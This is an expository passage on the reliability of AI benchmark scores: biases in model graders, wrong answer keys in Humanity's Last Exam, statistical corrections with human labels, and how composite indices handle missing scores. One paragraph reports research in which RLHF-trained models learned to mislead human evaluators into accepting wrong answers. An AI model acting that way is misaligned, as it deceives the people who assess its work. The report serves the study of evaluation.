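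Model graders tend to prefer their own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave its own about 25 points higher, while GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. They considered their data too limited for a firm conclusion. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred them.

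Some of a model's preference for its own answers is justified, because a strong model often does write the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known. Better models were generally better judges, and much of their preference for their own answers was justified. But when strong models answered wrongly, they were more inclined than weak ones to prefer their own answers.

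A model grader can favour related models because it makes the same mistakes, even if it does not recognise their output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A grader without an answer key would probably accept many of those answers.

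Length is a second source of bias. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues asked one version of GPT-4 to answer either concisely or in detail, and had a grader compare these answers with the model's ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers 64.3%. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, though longer answers are sometimes better. Evaluators can adjust for length, much as price statisticians adjust for quality.

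Confident wrong answers are harder to grade, because a grader that cannot answer the question itself can judge a response only by its tone and argument. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) compared the labels of several graders with human labels of 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. Graders did much worse on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. Giving them a correct reference answer written by a person helped a great deal. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely when given these references than the much larger GPT-4o did when given references written by a model.

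The case for matching answers against a key is strong when a key exists. The grading instructions for Humanity's Last Exam leave a grader model little room to favour answers from its own model family, and a confident tone does not make a wrong number match the key. The quality of the score then depends on the quality of the key.

### Keys and questions written by models

Evaluators often use models to write tests as well as grade them. A model might write a question and answer from a document, or answer the same question many times so that the most common answer can serve as the key. That answer may still be wrong, since agreement between attempts only shows that the model is consistent.

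Another method is to generate questions along with a program that calculates their answers. *VeRA* (2026) does this for competition mathematics. Experts checked 220 newly generated questions and answers and found no errors, but 11 of the questions only restated existing ones. For the other 209, zero errors means the true error rate is below 1.4% with 95% confidence, if errors are independent. They may not be, because variants of the same problem share an answer program, and a mistake in the program would affect them all. Counting each family of variants once leaves 149 cases and raises the limit to 2.0%.

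The same method did worse when it had to make questions harder. Experts passed 1,733 of 2,299 candidates (75%) on their first check, and repairs made another 454 acceptable. Without the audit, about one in four of these questions would have entered the test with a fault.

Audits of generated items often check less than a reader might think. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests whether misleading texts can lead a model to a wrong answer. Six annotators from the research group helped check a sample of 150 items, with two annotators per item, and both approved the texts for 149 of them. The annotators assumed that the underlying facts were correct, so the 99.3% approval rate measures only whether the texts support the intended answers, which could still be false.

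*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) uses test items made of pairs of cases that differ in one piece of evidence. Reviewers checked 400 of the 6,913 pairs and found that the evidence had been changed as intended in 389 (97.25%). They took the original labels as given, so the result does not establish that every label is correct, a limit the paper acknowledges. The errors they found were corrected before the experiments. If only the sampled pairs were corrected, about 180 faulty pairs probably remained among the other 6,513.

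### What audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

People can also write bad answer keys, including the experts who contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, and it is probably a solid at room temperature.

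FutureHouse's 29% is partly imputed, because the audit combined human review with analysis by AI. It also covers only two subjects. Phan and colleagues ran their own checks in response and estimated expert disagreement with the answers at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The 18% rose to 25% when each question had a single reviewer, which is much closer to FutureHouse's figure. Some of the difference between the audits therefore comes from how many experts have to agree before an answer counts as wrong.

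Zhai and colleagues separately reviewed the problem, the answer and the reasoning in the questions they could not confirm as written. Among these questions, 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine were wrong. In engineering and the humanities, the reviewers marked roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers as uncertain. An overall error rate for the exam would have to include a guess about all the uncertain answers.

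Zhai and colleagues also used models to help check the answer key. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, and reviewers treated the results as evidence of whether the key was correct. This is a sensible way to find suspicious questions, but models that share a mistake can make a correct key look wrong, and changing the key to match their answer would raise their scores. Zhai and colleagues therefore left the final decision to human experts. Their paper comes from Alibaba, which also developed Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the models in the paper's main results. That model gained 8.2 points from the revision, about the same as its competitors, so there is no sign that the new keys favour it.

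### How wrong keys change scores

Wrong keys usually lower a model's score, but they can also raise it. If a share *w* of the keys is wrong, the score is (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *m*, where *a* is the model's accuracy on questions with a correct key and *m* is how often its answer matches a wrong key.

With 15.4% of answer keys wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 84.6%. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. If the 15.4% applies to the questions it answered, and it never matched a wrong key, it was right on 87.7% of the questions with correct keys. If it matched half of the wrong keys, that figure falls to 78.6%. A model could match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the contributor, or because it had seen the published answers in training or found them online. Once scores approach 84.6%, a further rise may be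 a sign of leaked answers.

Wrong answer keys can change scores substantially. On text questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 19% to 49%, which put GPT-5.2 ahead. Across all text questions, the ranking of the seven models in the main results stayed the same, but correcting the exam narrowed the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 from 15.5 percentage points to 11.8.

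Errors in the exam had also made the models look overconfident. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. On the questions with changes, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision, because many answers that had counted as confident mistakes were correct. Evaluators who use calibration as a sign of trustworthiness would have blamed the model for the exam's errors.

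### Human graders disagree too

Defenders of model graders can point out that people are an imperfect standard. Professionals comparing work for GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time, only five points more often than the model grader agreed with them (66%). On the chatbot questions, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. The software maintainers in METR's study often rejected human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted.

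People share some of the graders' weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training models on human approval made them more convincing but not more accurate at the tasks tested. After this training, people accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks.

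People do not always agree with each other, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a model grader agree with them 100% of the time. But a model grader that matches the human agreement rate is still not interchangeable with human graders, because different people make partly different mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Three runs of one model grader tend to repeat the same error, so the majority stays close to 80%. Using graders from different developers helps more, but less than using independent people would, because models so often give the same wrong answers. Human errors are not fully independent either, since experts who trained in the same field may share a misconception.

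## Correcting model-graded scores with human labels

When people re-grade some of the answers, an evaluator can use their verdicts to measure the model grader's accuracy and to correct the whole score. The re-graded answers form a calibration sample, in which each answer has both a human and a model verdict.

To correct a model-graded score, an evaluator needs separate rates for errors that raise the score and errors that lower it, because an agreement rate combines the two. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a grader that agrees with people on 90% of answers can make a score up to 10 points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions for two models, it can rank them wrongly even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart.

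### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the grader marks as positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it marks as negative. For an accuracy rate, correct answers are the positive cases and incorrect answers are the negative ones.

The answers that a grader passes are a mix of correct answers it recognised and incorrect answers it let through. On average, this gives:

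raw score = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the tested model gets 500 of 1,000 answers right. The grader passes 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the incorrect ones, so a true accuracy of 50% appears as 60%.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

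true rate = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

The denominator, 0.6, is also the fraction of the true accuracy gap between two models that remains in their graded scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same error rates to show that the direction of the bias depends on the model's true accuracy. This grader overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%, so a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader is no better than guessing, and no correction is possible because the denominator is zero.

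These corrections all treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that the evaluator has a fixed rule for settling disagreements. If the labels are wrong, the corrected score reproduces their errors.

The formula can also correct for errors by human graders. METR divided each acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for its software maintainers' inconsistency, which is the same as using the formula with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. This is correct only if the maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they wrongly accepted 5% of bad patches, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of 46% rather than 50%.

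### When failures are rare

In a safety test, the positive case is usually a violation. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 100 of 10,000 responses, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98. The grader flags 90 of the violations but also 198 of the 9,900 safe responses. A true violation rate of 1% therefore appears as 2.88%, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the raw rate falls only to 2.44%.

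The Rogan–Gladen formula turns 2.88% back into 1%, but only if the evaluator knows the specificity almost exactly:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.985 | 1.56% |
| 0.980 | 1.00% |
| 0.975 | 0.43% |
| 0.970 | Below zero |

Few calibration samples are large enough to distinguish between these values. With 200 human-labelled safe responses, the standard error of the specificity is about 1 percentage point, which adds an error of about 1.1 points to the corrected rate, more than the violation rate itself.

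### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator averages the grader's verdicts over the large set of cases, then adds the average difference between human and model verdicts in the calibration sample:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *g*ᵢ + (1/*m*) Σ (*h*ⱼ − *g*ⱼ)

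Here *g* is the model's verdict and *h* the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first sum covers the *n* cases that only the model has graded, and the second covers the *m* cases in the calibration sample. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, also has two parts:

variance = Var(*g*)/*n* + Var(*h* − *g*)/*m*

The first part is cheap to reduce, because the model can grade more cases. Only more human labels can reduce the second.

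Suppose the grader from the accuracy example passes 60% of 10,000 answers, and people label another 200 as a calibration sample. Among these 200, people accept 100 and the grader passes 120. The grader wrongly fails 10 and wrongly passes 30, so the average of *h* − *g* is (10 − 30)/200 = −0.10. The corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, or 50%. Var(*g*) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and Var(*h* − *g*) is 40/200 − 0.10² = 0.19. The variance of the estimate is 0.24/10,000 + 0.19/200 = 0.00097, which gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points.

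A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's verdicts by a weight that minimizes the variance of the estimate. A worse grader gets a lower weight. In the example, the best weight is about 0.61. The table compares the methods on the same data, and its last column gives the number of human labels needed to reach the same precision without a grader.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Equivalent human labels |
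|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model-graded score | 60% | 0.5 | n/a |
| The 200 human labels alone | 50% | 3.5 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | 4.6 | 116 |
| PPI | 50% | 3.1 | 257 |
| PPI++ | 50% | 2.8 | 316 |

The raw score has by far the smallest standard error, but it is the only wrong estimate. Rogan–Gladen is less precise here than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate how often the grader errs, while PPI also uses them as direct evidence of how many answers are correct.

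Gains in practice are similar in size. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of the top four results in a shopping search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries graded by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give on their own. Adding only 3,000 graded queries gave nearly the same result.

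### Random samples and shifted samples

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods when the calibration sample is a random subset of the data. They prove that, in large samples, PPI++ has the lowest variance, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen, unless the grader is perfect. The difference is greatest for weak graders. In simulations where the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

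They also tested the methods on user votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 10% of each set of votes as the calibration sample. The 90% confidence intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Width of interval (points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

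An interval 76 points wide is almost useless, and PPI++ doesn't seem to have helped either. Each calibration sample had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The graders in this test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were often little better than chance at predicting which answer people would prefer.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan–Gladen, because calibration samples are often not random. They may contain answers from other models that people labelled months earlier. If the share of correct answers has changed since then, PPI is biased, even if the grader's error rates are the same.

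The grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the tested model is right 50% of the time, but 75% of the answers in the calibration sample are correct. At 75%, the grader's two kinds of error cancel out, so the average difference between human and model verdicts is zero, and PPI leaves the model-graded score of 60% unchanged. If only 25% of the calibration answers are correct, PPI overcorrects and gives 40%. Rogan–Gladen gives 50% in both cases because its estimate doesn't depend on the share of calibration answers that are correct.

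Rogan–Gladen fails when the error rates change, for example when a new model writes more persuasive wrong answers. If the specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and the evaluator still uses 0.7, a true accuracy of 50% is estimated as 58%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, and correcting each group before averaging. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also describes a method that lets error rates differ between kinds of output. This only helps with differences the evaluator has thought to record.

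PPI++ is better when humans have labeled a fresh random sample of the tested model's own answers. Rogan–Gladen is better when the labels come from an older sample with a different share of correct answers, provided the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new answers. A fresh sample is safer if the evaluator can collect one, because it does not require that assumption.

### How many labels, and of what kind

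A confidence interval for a corrected score has to include the uncertainty of the correction. For Rogan–Gladen, Lee and colleagues use this variance, with small adjustments for small samples:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *p* is the raw score, *θ* the corrected score, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The calibration sample contains *m*₀ negative and *m*₁ positive cases. In simulations with 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored the grader's errors almost never contained it, except at a few values where the bias was small.

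Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration cases are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is favourable because the corrected score is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. The score is zero because the grader, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, passes 30% of answers, the same share it would pass if every answer were wrong. By the same formula, an interval of that width takes roughly 650 cases when the true accuracy is 50%, compared with about 380 using human labels alone.

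Rogan–Gladen is more precise than human labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even with unlimited model-graded cases. The range of true scores for which the grader then helps depends on how accurate it is:

| Sensitivity and specificity | True scores for which Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone |
|---|---|
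| 0.85 or lower | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | About 1% to 99% |

Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena. None met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini met it. So a grader can be worth using on one task but not on another.

The mix of labelled cases also matters. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a pilot sample of about ten positive and ten negative cases, then using the estimated error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For the safety grader above, their rule gives about 15 safe responses for every violation, because the uncertainty about false alarms matters most. Evaluators can follow such a rule only if they can find enough cases of each kind before people label them.

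### The limit on saved labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat PPI++ when verdicts are pass or fail and people label a random sample. Even with unlimited model verdicts, PPI++ can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between human and model verdicts. In the accuracy example *ρ*² is 0.375, so 200 human labels with a model grader can give at most the precision of 320 without one.

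Their main result concerns a grader that agrees with people no more often than the tested model is right. If the model is right on 90% of questions, for example, the grader agrees with people on at most 90%. For such a grader, *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 as long as the agreement is at least 50%, so the grader reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and 100 wrong. A grader with 90% agreement also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, it fails all 100 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 100 correct answers that it also fails. Half of the 200 failed answers are then correct, and each human label combined with the grader's scores is worth 1.8 labels used without them. If the grader instead misses 50 wrong answers and fails 50 correct ones, each label is worth only about 1.25. A high agreement rate doesn't help much if the tested model's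 errors are as rare as the grader's.

In the experiments, model grading saved fewer human labels than the theory allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B in turn as the answer key. The value of a label rose above two only when these models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It always stayed below two when GPT-4 graded chatbot answers. Letting a grader give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped somewhat, but the value remained below two when the grader assessed a stronger model.

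### Grading frontier models

The limit matters most for the newest models, because the available graders are often older or weaker. In an extreme case, the new model is right wherever the grader would be right, and on some further questions too. Dorner and colleagues show that, on questions with two possible answers, combining human labels with such a grader's scores makes each human label worth at most 1.125 labels used alone. Without a correction, the grader would rank several such models in reverse order, because it marks them wrong only on questions where they are right and it is wrong.

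An evaluator can't safely reuse one model's correction for another, since the grader may be more lenient with some models, such as those from its own developer. Correcting the scores of ten models with 200 human labels each therefore takes 2,000 labels, and for frontier models these often have to come from experts.

Safety tests can fall under the limit even when the grader is more capable than the tested model, because the limit applies unless the grader agrees with people more often than the model behaves safely. In the violation example, the grader agrees with people on 97.9% of responses, but the model is safe 99% of the time. With PPI++, each human label is therefore worth only about 1.4 labels without the grader. If GPT-6 Astra really withstood 99.79% of hidden instructions, a grader would have to agree with people on more than 99.79% of those cases to avoid the limit.

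There are two main ways around this limit. The first is to make grading easier than the task. A grader that compares an answer with a reliable key may make far fewer mistakes than a model that has to solve the problem. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from two to four.

The second is to choose which cases people label, because the limit assumes a random sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model grade everything, then having people label more of the cases where its ratings predict theirs poorly. This suits rare violations. In the example with 10,000 responses, people could check all 288 flagged responses and a random 1,000 of the other 9,712. They would find 90 violations among the flagged responses and scale up the number found in the random 1,000 to estimate how many the grader had missed. The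 standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points, compared with roughly 0.3 if people labeled 1,288 randomly chosen responses.

This method is weakest at estimating the violations that the grader missed, because the random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses would contain only one of them on average. Even if people found none in the sample, up to about 0.3% of all unflagged responses could still be violations at 95% confidence, which is large compared with a total rate of 1%.

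## Missing benchmark scores and composite indices

Correcting a grader's errors does not fill in missing scores, and most scores are missing because nobody runs every model on every benchmark and developers do not publish every result. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the cells in the resulting table. After they merged near-duplicates and removed models and benchmarks with few results, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with scores in 2,604 of 11,172 cells (23.3%).

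A composite index combines results from several benchmarks into one number per model. Whoever calculates one needs a rule for the empty cells.

### How the rule can change the ranking

Suppose three models have these scores, in percent:

| | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 88 | 66 | – |
| Model C | – | 76 | 46 |

Model A beats B on both benchmarks they share, and C beats A on both benchmarks they share. The overall ranking nevertheless depends on the rule:

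| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete models | 66.7 | – | – | A only |
| Count empty cells as zero | 66.7 | 51.3 | 40.7 | A, B, C |
| Average the scores that exist | 66.7 | 77.0 | 61.0 | B, A, C |
| Predict the empty cells, then average | 66.7 | 63.7 | 72.7 | C, A, B |
| Item response theory (ability, with A set to 0) | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | C, A, B |

Averaging only the existing scores favours B, which has no score on the hard benchmark, and disadvantages C, which has none on the easy one. The predictions in the fourth row use each model's average gap to A. B trails A by 3 points on average, so its predicted score on the hard benchmark is 37. C leads A by 6, so its predicted score on the easy one is 96.

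Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a common version of it for single questions:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, which determines how quickly the probability rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The evaluator estimates all three from the available results but reports only *θ*. The same formula works for whole benchmarks if the score replaces the probability. The last row of the table uses it with *a* = 1 for every benchmark.

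This method leaves the cells empty but still relies on an assumption about them. Both its ranking and the prediction rule's put C first because they rest on the assumption that C would have done about as well on the easy benchmark as expected from its other scores. If C would have scored below 78 there, its true average is lower than A's.

### Predicting the empty cells

Matrix completion means predicting the empty cells of a table from the filled ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a program for this called BenchPress. It relies on correlations between benchmark scores. A model that does well on one difficult mathematics test, for example, usually does well on others.

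BenchPress first stretches the percentage scale near its ends, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. For each empty cell, it starts from the overall average and adds the amounts by which that model and that benchmark usually differ from it. It then adds a correction calculated from two numbers that describe the model and two that describe the benchmark, and converts the result back to the original scale. In the completed table, models differ mainly in general capability and, to a lesser extent, in whether they lean towards coding and long documents or towards competition mathematics and web research.

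To test the program, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and compared them with the predictions:

| What BenchPress knew about the model | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| A random half of its scores | 4.6 |
| Up to five selected benchmarks | 3.93 |
| One score of a new model | 9.20 |
| Five scores of a new model | 4.83 |
| Ten scores of a new model | 2.57 |

For the new models, BenchPress could use only data on models released earlier. The five selected benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles).

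Five scores therefore seem enough for a rough picture of a model, but some of these figures understate the prediction error. In every row except the top one, the scores that BenchPress was given count as predictions with zero error. If a new model has 30 published scores and BenchPress is given ten of them, a third of the errors are zero by definition. The five benchmarks were also the ones that worked best on this table, so the 3.93 figure does not come from an independent test.

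A median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. BenchPress ranked 92.1% of model pairs correctly when their true scores were at least five points apart, but including closer pairs lowered this to 83.8%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore suggest using the predictions to decide which benchmarks are worth running. They also trained a second program to estimate how reliable each prediction is. The median error was 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable.

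### What developers choose to publish

Each of these tests hid a published score, so they cannot measure BenchPress's error on scores that nobody published. Economists likewise cannot check the imputed rents of homes from which they never get another response.

Classical matrix completion assumes that entries are missing at random (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*). Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that their table breaks this assumption because popular models have many more scores on popular benchmarks, a pattern they call structured missingness. It need not cause much bias if the gaps depend only on recorded facts. For example, an old model may have no score on a new benchmark simply because its developer had moved on by the time the benchmark appeared.

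Evaluators can leave most cells empty on purpose. Hofmann and colleagues choose each question according to how the model answered the previous ones, so a strong model gets harder questions. The answers that determined which questions were skipped are all recorded, so the missing-at-random condition holds. On MMLU, this method gave more valid and more stable results than a random sample with fifty times as many questions.

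If a developer decides which scores to publish after seeing them, the unpublished scores may not be missing at random, because the decision can depend on their values. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, and the model scores 5 points above what its general ability would predict on five of them and 5 points below on the other five. If the developer publishes only the better five, a program that uses those scores will overestimate the model's ability by 5 points and its unpublished scores by 10. Testing the program by hiding some of the published scores and predicting them from the rest would not reveal the problem, because the predictions would be perfect.

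The published scores can be too high as well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' figures may be higher than independent tests would give, and that a different testing setup can shift a score by more than 5 points. When several sources gave a score for the same cell, they preferred release announcements to leaderboards, so any inflation in developers' figures carries over into the table and the predictions. It is unclear how much of the table this affects, because the paper implies in one place that about half of the scores come from the model's own developer and says in another that about four in five do.

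In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while 16 runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, averaged 55%. Epoch believes that different test settings caused the difference. The 10-point gap is more than twice BenchPress's typical error.

A developer's score is still an observed component, because someone ran the test. The bias comes from which results reach the public. It is hard to measure without access to the unpublished results, and neither Zeng and Papailiopoulos nor Epoch estimates its size.

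### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory to place models on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The formula predicts that a model with an ECI of 150 will score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The ECI scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

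Epoch fits the formula to the available scores and does not fill in the missing ones. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how capable a model is. Epoch reports a 90% interval for each model, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for selective reporting, because the formula has no term for why a score is missing.

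Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. To reduce the effect, it runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. It lists 13 benchmarks that it runs itself, 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 with scores reported by developers. These counts do not give the share of scores that come from developers. Epoch added the developer-reported benchmarks mainly to cover older tests, so selective reporting probably affects older models most.

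Epoch AI lists the source of each input score in its public database. The index value itself is always imputed, because it is a parameter of a fitted curve. It can change even when a model's own scores have not, because new results for other models change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks.

Gaps make two parts of the fit less reliable:

- **New benchmarks.** Few models have done well on the newest tests, so most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says that this probably makes those benchmarks look harder than they are.
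- **Uneven abilities.** A single scale assumes that a model's strength on one kind of test carries over to others. Epoch AI describes a model whose mathematics scores match an ECI of 160 but whose weaker results elsewhere bring it down to 155. If its developer had published only the mathematics scores, its index would be about 160. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

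Some researchers therefore prefer several scales. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. Hofmann and colleagues also got better results with a separate scale for each of their six benchmarks than with a single scale for all six. However, more scales require more data, which is scarcest for the models with the most missing scores.

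### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, which the company's *AI Model Evaluations* describes as independent. The company runs the tests itself, so it does not depend on what developers choose to publish. But a weighted average needs a result from every evaluation, whereas item response theory can work when models have been tested on different benchmarks.

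The way an index handles a missing score can change a model's total by several points. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists a total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, each counting for a quarter. If the science result were missing and the index averaged the other three, the total would rise to 30.4. Counting science as zero would lower it to 22.8. Raschka's site shows a category as not available if an input is missing and keeps a reported zero as zero, so readers can tell the two apart.

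The company has also labelled some index scores, especially those of older models, as estimates that await independent evaluation. Readers can see from the label that the total is not based entirely on measured results, but not which parts are missing or how the company estimated them.

Even when every input exists, readers may not be able to reproduce the total exactly from the published results. According to Raschka, Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase Elo rating used in the total, while the rating on its website can change later. This resembles carry-forward imputation, since an older value is used in place of the current one. Freezing the rating keeps a model's total from changing every time a competitor enters the comparison.

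### A floor value for missing probabilities

Researchers often study the inner workings of open models, which anyone can download, and hope that the findings also apply to closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how similarly different models react to the same changes. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from prompts with a true-or-false question and recorded how much each deletion changed each model's log-odds, which measure how strongly it favours "true" over "false". They calculated the squared correlation between the changes in two models. A value of 1 means the models' reactions are perfectly proportional.

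Some values were missing because providers of hosted models return probabilities only for the 19 most likely first tokens (words or parts of words). When a model is almost certain that the answer is "true", "false" may not be on the list, which leaves the log-odds undefined. The gaps therefore occur where the model is most confident, rather than at random.

In the main analysis, Chlenski and colleagues used only sentences for which both models had a value, and the median fidelity between an open and a hosted model was .404. As a check, they replaced every undefined value with a floor just beyond the most extreme value observed for that model, and the median fell to .165.

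The floor has a large effect because it assigns a deleted sentence an extreme influence, whatever its real influence was. For GPT-4.1, it supplied 15% of the values but 81% of their variance, and correlations depend heavily on extreme values. The same floor changed the median agreement between models' answers, as opposed to their reactions, by at most .015, so a rule that barely affects one measure can still badly distort another that uses the same data.

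Chlenski and colleagues conclude that the drop comes from the imputation, not from a real difference between the models. Pairs of open models have no missing values, and their median of .399 is close to .404, which supports this conclusion. But dropping incomplete cases removes about a quarter of the sentences in a typical comparison with GPT-4.1, so the result provides little information about how that model reacts when it is most certain.

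### Small gaps in a few models

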